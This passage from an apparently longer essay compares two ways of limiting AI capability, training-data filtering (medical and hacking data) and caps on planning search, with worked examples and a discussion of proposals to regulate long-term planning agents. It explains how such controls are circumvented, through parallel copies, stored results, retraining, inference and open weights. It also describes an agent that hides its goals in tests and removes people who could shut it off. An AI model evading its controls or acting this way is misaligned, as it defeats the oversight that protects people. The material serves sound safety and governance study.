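A filter that drops whole documents also removes harmless text, and it can miss fragments that teach the unwanted ability. The language model GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from English documents that quoted a few French phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore compared dropping documents with dropping individual tokens.

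In one study, researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove a model's medical ability without damaging its ability in biology, a closely related subject. One text they labeled describes a water-saving way to grow vegetables and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can drop just the medical words.

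The experiments used two ways of dropping a token. In the first, the model still reads the medical words but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. The second method had the larger effect.

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by training models with 521 million parameters, removing 3% to 50% of the tokens. When the filters worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, the token filter worsened predictions of biology text less.

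They also measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times more training computation a filtered model used than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text about as well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for the token filter with placeholders and about 30-fold for the document filter.

All the filtered models of this size scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except for a slight loss in biology with token filtering. According to a judge model, the models with token filtering were about ten times less likely to answer common health questions correctly. One answer began by calling bone cysts "a type of bacteria".

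The exam scores show little of how much more the token filter removed than the document filter, because a slowdown of 30 was already enough to bring a small model close to chance. On the health questions, which required written answers, the document filter did much less damage than the token filter.

The filtered models were also harder to retrain than a model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much retraining text as the RMU model, and the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much.

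A model that knows nothing about a subject might be hard to control when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford found that this depended on how the training data was filtered. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer other questions. The token-filtered model, which was trained with placeholders, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused no more of the others. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model only has to recognize words it has rarely or never seen in training. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not use this crude signal to allow questions about one and forbid questions about the other.

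### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI restricted the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and said it did not want an open model to advance the limits of hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to develop the model, but kept general programming data.

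Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

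The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they lowered the score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points gained from the new training.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of Moonshot's announcement, reports that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot gave it more training after the initial stage. The company traced this to security material in its general training text and security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both, but most of the improvement remained.

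### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that the first two trials removed facts and Moonshot tried to remove a skill. Which drug treats which infection is hard to work out from general principles, so a model that has never read about it has little to reason from. Finding a flaw in a program depends mostly on understanding programs, and Moonshot deliberately kept the data that teach this. Rathi and Radford point out that their filter detects text about a subject, but some text can improve an ability without mentioning the subject. Much ordinary programming practice probably improves hacking in this way.

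The design of the tests supports this explanation. The exams in the first two trials required the models to recall facts they had never read. In Moonshot's test, according to Maier, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, so it had much of the information specific to the task. The results are therefore more consistent than the scores suggest, because Moonshot's test was more like the questions that O'Brien and colleagues asked with the abstract supplied, on which their filtered models also did well.

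General ability does not fully explain skill at hacking, though. Kimi K3 was a strong model but solved only a third of the tasks. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, yet did very badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Hacking seems to depend on a lot of practice with software. That practice is easier to withhold than general intelligence, but withholding it would also ruin the model as a programmer.

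Test difficulty could also explain part of the difference. A score of 90.5% is close to the maximum, where even a large change in ability moves the score only a little. Comparing odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed, partly corrects for this. The odds were 0.5 for K3, 9.5 for the version without the cuts and 4.3 for the released model, so the new training multiplied them by about 19 and the cuts divided them by about 2.2. By this measure the cuts look more effective than the 9.5-point loss suggests, but they still undid only a small part of the gain. A harder test might have shown a wider gap between the versions with and without the cuts.

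The exams have the opposite problem, because a filter can reduce a weak model to guessing by removing a modest amount of knowledge. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 50% on the original questions, only 25 points above chance.

Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the near-chance scores. A model with 1.8 billion parameters reasons poorly and could not work out much medicine from biology, even if a better reasoner could. Small models trained on old text, such as talkie-1930, had a similar weakness. The scores therefore show that small models do not fill the gap in their training data, but they are weaker evidence about a model with trillions of parameters.

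Another difference is that Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and any material about hacking in K3's initial training was left in. The other two trials filtered the text from the beginning. If Moonshot had done the same, the score might have been much lower, so its result is poor evidence about how well filtering can work on skills.

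Separating these explanations would require filtering a factual subject out of a very large model's training data and a skill out of a small model's, in both cases from the start of training. The existing trials cover only facts in small models and a skill in a large one. For now, the distinction between facts and skills is the best-supported explanation, because it also accounts for what happened when *Deep Ignorance* supplied the missing facts, but nobody knows how much of the difference it explains.

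Moonshot's trial is the most relevant to whether data can limit a planner, but it is also the least controlled. Exploiting a flaw takes a series of steps, each chosen for its predicted result, while an exam question requires one answer. None of the trials tried to remove the ability to plan, and the two that brought scores down to chance did not test that ability.

### Whether filtering gets stronger with scale

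Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The compute slowdown increased with size for every kind of filter. If this trend held for larger models, filtering would work best on the most capable ones, where it matters most.

A growing slowdown doesn't mean that a larger filtered model knows less medicine, however. For an ordinary model, the error in predicting medical text shrinks roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is the computation used in training. For a filtered model it shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−*b′*</sup>, and Rathi and Radford found that *b′* is smaller than *b*. The computation an ordinary model would need to match the filtered one is then

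$$C_{\text{eq}} = k\,C^{\,b'/b}, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eq}}} = \frac{1}{k}\,C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

where *k* is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that *b′* is half of *b*. Training with 100 times as much computation then makes the slowdown ten times larger. But *C*<sub>eq</sub> is also ten times larger, so the filtered model has learned as much medicine as an ordinary model with ten times the earlier training. The filter holds the model further behind its unfiltered twin, while the model's own knowledge of the subject still increases. A developer who worries about a particular level of ability needs to know *C*<sub>eq</sub>, and the slowdown alone does not reveal it.

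A filter can also miss some of the data it is meant to remove. Suppose the delivery robot's operator had logged 1,000 tries of the School–Clinic crossing, and a filter deleted 99% of them. About ten would remain, as many as the robot needed to plan the route with the original log. Larger models usually train on more text, so a filter with the same error rate leaves them more examples, and models that learn better may also need fewer. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering gets more effective as models grow to some size and then less effective, because very capable models learn a forbidden subject from a few missed passages or a few examples at run time.

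Some of their own results make this worry more plausible. When they deliberately added mistakes to the filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Larger filtered models also needed less retraining, as a share of their original training computation, to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts. And because models can combine hints that look harmless individually, a filter may find nothing to flag in a passage that helps the model.

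A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that when the filter removed far more text than necessary, large enough models could still learn most harmless subjects from what was left, although performance dropped somewhat on all subjects. Labeling is another difficulty. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than the models they were training, to help label the text, but a company training the most capable model in the world has no better model to use.

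The evidence that filtering improves with scale therefore comes from models that are small by 2026 standards, and the claim that this trend later reverses has little experimental support. *Deep Ignorance* covers only one model size, so it can't show a trend, and Moonshot's late removal doesn't test for one. The trend is a good reason to try filtering on larger models, but a developer can't use it to predict what a model a thousand times larger would learn from the passages the filter misses.

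Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even if the trend reversed. A model that has to work out a forbidden subject from fragments will probably reason about it at length in writing, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. This helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but once a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, other people can run it without a monitor.

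## Limiting search compared with limiting inputs

Filtering training data limits a model's knowledge but not how its planner uses the knowledge that remains. A developer can instead leave the knowledge intact and set a *search limit*, which caps the planner's computation, the number of steps it looks ahead, or the number of candidate plans it compares, or restricts the actions it may consider.

### Four ways to limit a planner

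A cap on computation limits how much an agent can compute for each decision. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research, argued that such caps would not constrain advanced agents. Several people can run copies of one agent at the same time, each within the cap. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next. It can also retrain its model on a plan that took a long search to find, and then produce that plan in a single step.

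Limiting how far a planner looks ahead limits which consequences can affect its choices. A delivery robot that looks only two moves ahead cannot find, from the Depot, any route that leads to the Clinic. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of limited lookahead on a small language model that answered questions by following links through a network of facts. When the model chose whichever next link looked best, its accuracy fell quickly as the questions required more steps. When it first simulated where each link would lead, accuracy fell more slowly. The first step mattered most, since all the methods did equally well when the researchers forced the right one and all failed when they forced a wrong one that looked good.

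Wang and colleagues also proved that in some environments one step of lookahead finds the best plan, while every method that scores only the next step gets no reward. But the scores in this proof need not reflect anything that happens later. If a model has learned how things usually turn out from each position, its score for the next step already reflects later steps, and a cap on lookahead reduces its performance much less. This is how MuZero could play Atari games well with a single simulation.

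A cap on the number of candidate plans bounds the chance of finding one that works. If each candidate works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1% and a cap of 20 candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If ten people each run the system up to the cap, they try 200 candidates in total, and the chance rises to 87%. A better model, with *p* at 10%, reaches 88% in one run within the cap.

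Limiting the permitted actions limits what a plan can contain. If the operator forbids the robot to drive east, it loses 12 of its 30 trips. Only four of the lost trips go to the Clinic, and the robot can still get there from the Market by driving north. Forbidding the two moves that end at the Clinic would remove only the five trips to the Clinic, but the operator has to know in advance which moves are harmful at which corners. This is harder to know for software agents, since running a program or sending a message can have almost any effect. Osogami expects designers to exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, but warns that a long sequence of harmless actions can also have a dangerous result.

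### A million sequences

Suppose a planner can choose among ten actions at each of six steps, which gives 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, possible sequences. If the developer allows only 1,000 evaluations per decision, the planner can compare every three-step sequence (10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000), but it can't evaluate the results of the last three steps.

Sometimes the planner can avoid this loss with a better algorithm. In a town with 16 corners, many sequences pass through the same places. The planner can work backward from the last step, finding the best action at each corner for each number of steps left. This takes 16 × 10 × 6 = 960 evaluations, which is within the cap.

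If every sequence leads to a different position, the shortcut doesn't exist and the cap has a real cost. Suppose the first three steps earn between 0 and 100 points, and so do the best three steps that can follow them. All amounts are equally likely, and the two halves are unrelated. The capped planner chooses its first three steps, carries them out, and then plans the remaining three with another 1,000 evaluations. Its average result depends on whether it has a learned estimate of how much each position is worth:

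| Planner | Sequences evaluated | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,000,000 | 196 |
| Capped, no estimate of later points | 2,000 | 150 |
| Capped, estimate off by up to 50 points | 2,000 | 189 |
| Capped, estimate off by up to 10 points | 2,000 | 194 |

Without an estimate of a position's value, the planner earns almost 100 points in the first half but ends up in a random position, where the best continuation is worth 50 on average. With an estimate, it can give up a few points early to reach a better position. An estimate that is off by up to 50 points in either direction still recovers about 85% of the loss.

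The cap therefore limits this planner mainly when its model is poor. But if the training data contain nothing about the later positions and no pattern connects them to familiar ones, the estimate is useless and the planner is back at 150.

### How much training replaces how much search

The best-known measurement of the trade-off between training and search is in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones varied the search tree for each move from one node to 512. Networks with ten times as much training computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the minimum of one node. At that rate, 100 times as much training would make up for a cut from 512 nodes to two or three.

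Jones was surprised that search could so easily replace training, because searching for one move uses far less computation than a training run. Jones suggests this is because a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Hex also suits this substitution because a program that knows the rules can play unlimited practice games. Search chose the moves in those games, so limiting search in the finished program does not limit the search used in training.

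Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a 2023 estimate for language models by the research group Epoch AI. Using ten times as much computation at run time improved results about as much as using three to ten times as much in initial training, though the gains often leveled off after a few such increases. If so, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and run with 100 times the usual computation would perform like one trained with between 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a model well below the threshold could perform like one above it. Ord also points out that a user can spend 1,000 times as much on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest. Someone who wants a few dangerous answers can therefore afford much more search per answer than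 a company serving millions of people.

Developers can also get more out of a fixed amount of run-time computation by training a different model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with equal budgets for training and for answering. The small models trained on much more text and made more attempts at each question. On a test of simple reasoning, a model with 37 million parameters, whose budget allowed about 27 attempts per question, solved 57.9% of the questions. The best model trained in the standard proportions had 901 million parameters and a budget that allowed one attempt, and it solved 18.4%. A regulator who capped computation would have recorded the same amount for both models.

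The small models also scored higher on the other seven tests, but this is limited evidence about capable systems. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on three tests even the higher scores were below 2%. Roberts and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, whether or not the model could have identified which attempt was right.

Search depends heavily on that last condition. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several answers and a scorer picks the best. In this model, extra attempts help more than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where the planner had an evaluation signal, an 8-billion-parameter model that looked ahead often did better than the much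 larger GPT-4o reasoning step by step. A planner trying to deceive a particular person has no such scorer and may get only one try.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematical proof does have a reliable scorer, and it is the clearest case of more search extending what a model can do. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force.

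OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running an internal model and able to run code and exchange messages. Some groups were asked to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI periodically passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time the agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

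A related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, had taken nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes effort would have used 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times as many. A cap on agent-hours high enough to solve the first problem might have prevented the solution of the second. OpenAI gives no comparison with a smaller group, so the minimum number of agents needed is unknown.

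OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the search, so the extra training may have contributed to the result. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI gave them the Euler solution to work from. But that solution came from the agents' own earlier search, so no one could have removed it from the training data. If a developer withholds knowledge that can be derived, search can produce it.

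### Restricting long-term planners

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed preventing developers from building the most capable *long-term planning agents*. These are systems designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. The proposal is stricter than a cap on a finished system's search.

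Cohen argued in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that an agent maximizing its reward over a long period has reason to remove anything that could interrupt the reward, including people who might switch it off. A sufficiently capable agent, he said, would succeed. Developers can't rule this out with tests, because giving the agent a real chance to escape is too dangerous, and a capable agent may recognize a fake chance and behave well until its release. Cohen therefore wanted to ban such agents above some level of capability until researchers know how to make them safe. He suggested estimating capability from the resources used in training, which he called a crude measure, and accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems.

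He had also designed a less drastic alternative. An agent works with one person in a sealed room and seeks only the reward it receives during that session, which ends before the door opens. It may understand the whole world, but nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. This limits the agent's goal to the session without limiting how far ahead it can plan, so the design avoids the weakness of a cap on lookahead. The drawback is that work is slower, since the outside world receives the agent's output only between sessions.

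One reply, the blog post *Existential Risks from AI?* (2024), disputes the psychology. It argues that reinforcement learning only makes some responses more likely than others, so the learner need not value reward or try to get it.

That may well describe a system that has only picked up habits from training. But the proposal covers systems that compare plans by how well they serve a long-term goal, so the goal is part of their calculation. The objection makes the rule harder to apply to language models, because it is difficult to tell from outside which kind of system a trained model is.

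Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects their actions to be no more competent than a person's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues, however, that even an AI that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could become far more capable than a person by running many copies that communicate quickly. The Navier–Stokes agents worked this way, though they were not pure imitators.

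Osogami shares Cohen's worry about long-term planners but thinks training computation is a poor measure of the danger, because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation at run time. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person has to approve more. If long experience shows that sequences of nine actions are very safe, regulators could allow ten. Only actions that affect the outside world would count, so the agent could think for any length of time. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to work together without coordinating.

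In the delivery town, the safe limit also depends on where the robot starts. A limit of two moves allows all 12 trips among the western corners and keeps a robot at the Depot from reaching the Clinic unsupervised, but the School is only one move from the Clinic. Osogami wants a limit that is safe from any normal starting point, because nobody can observe the full state of the world, and suggests that the starting point may matter little in practice. It matters in this town, where the only limit that is safe from every western corner is zero moves.

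### The two kinds of limit compared

| | Search limit | Input limit (withheld training data) |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | How much planning goes into a decision, or which actions a plan can include | Which facts the system has when it starts work |
| Who can check it | Whoever runs the system, from its records; outsiders need access to those records and can't see copies running elsewhere | Whoever holds the training data; outsiders can only test the finished model for gaps |
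| Cost in usefulness | Weaker results on all hard tasks, harmful or not, though the operator can adjust the cap for each task | Weaker results on the withheld subject and its neighbors, including for legitimate users |
| How it fails | Better models, better algorithms, parallel copies, stored results | Inference from other data, passages the filter missed, information at run time |
| Whether others can undo it after release | At once, if they have the weights and enough computing power | By supplying the missing information or retraining on it, which can take scarce data |

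A company that runs its own model can tighten a search limit on the day it discovers a problem, but it has to train a new model to withhold a subject that the current one has already learned.

Limiting inputs looks better than limiting search once the weights are public. Whoever runs the model then sets the search limit, so the developer's cap no longer matters, whereas the filtered biology models resisted thousands of steps of retraining. The price of computation still restrains some users, since few could pay for a search that costs millions of dollars, but the developer doesn't control that price.

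### When an input limit would hold

An input limit can keep a planner from a goal only if every workable plan depends on the withheld knowledge. To block the Clinic, the operator had to delete both of the moves that lead there. Four further conditions apply to the knowledge itself:

1. It is contingent, so the system can't work it out by reasoning alone.
2. The remaining data don't imply it.
3. It doesn't arrive at run time.
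4. The developer reliably identified it and removed every copy.

A random door code easily meets the first two conditions. It fails the third if the robot can watch someone type the code, and the fourth if one old email containing it stays in the data. The eastern streets are contingent too, but a model can guess many of them by extending the western pattern, and a robot that drives there can observe the rest. Skill at hacking largely fails the first condition, because a model can develop it from ordinary programming.

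The fourth condition is harder to check than it looks, even for the developer. Two mathematicians had used OpenAI's products while working on a problem related to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen their work. It also said it was unlikely that de-identified data from their use of the products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

All four conditions must hold. If a developer were 90% confident of each, and the chances were independent, they would be about 66% confident that all four hold. The conditions are most plausible for a short list of specific facts, such as codes, locations or the details of a laboratory procedure. They rule out consequentialist capability as a target, because a system can learn to compare plans from almost any subject.

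### Whether the limits cover for each other

Limiting search and limiting inputs each make up for some of the other's failures. Withholding a theorem does little if a model can prove it, but a tight cap on computation can prevent the model from finding the proof. A search cap does little if a better model can judge positions without searching, but that judgment needs data. If the robot has never entered the eastern district and its table only counts trials, another year of training on the western log won't help it learn which eastern crossing is closed.

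Other failures defeat both limits at once. If someone gives the robot the note "Depot to Clinic: east, east, north", it has both the missing streets and the finished plan, so it needs neither the log nor the search. A more capable model also weakens both limits, since it infers more from the same data and needs less search to use what it infers. As with Drexler's safeguards, each limit adds its full protection to the other's only if they fail independently.

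So a developer shouldn't multiply the two failure rates. Combining the two limits is strongest when the search limit applies to actions, because a system also gets new information by acting. An agent that can't open web pages can't look up the withheld subject, and a robot that may not drive east from the Bakery or the School can't record the streets beyond them. A cap on computation wouldn't prevent this, since the robot needs hardly any computation to drive into the district and record what it finds.

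This protection makes agents less useful, because people want agents that can look things up and act on what they find. OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet, so they could read it but could not change anything outside. A developer could also remove the withheld subject from such a copy, but would then have to filter it as carefully as the training data.
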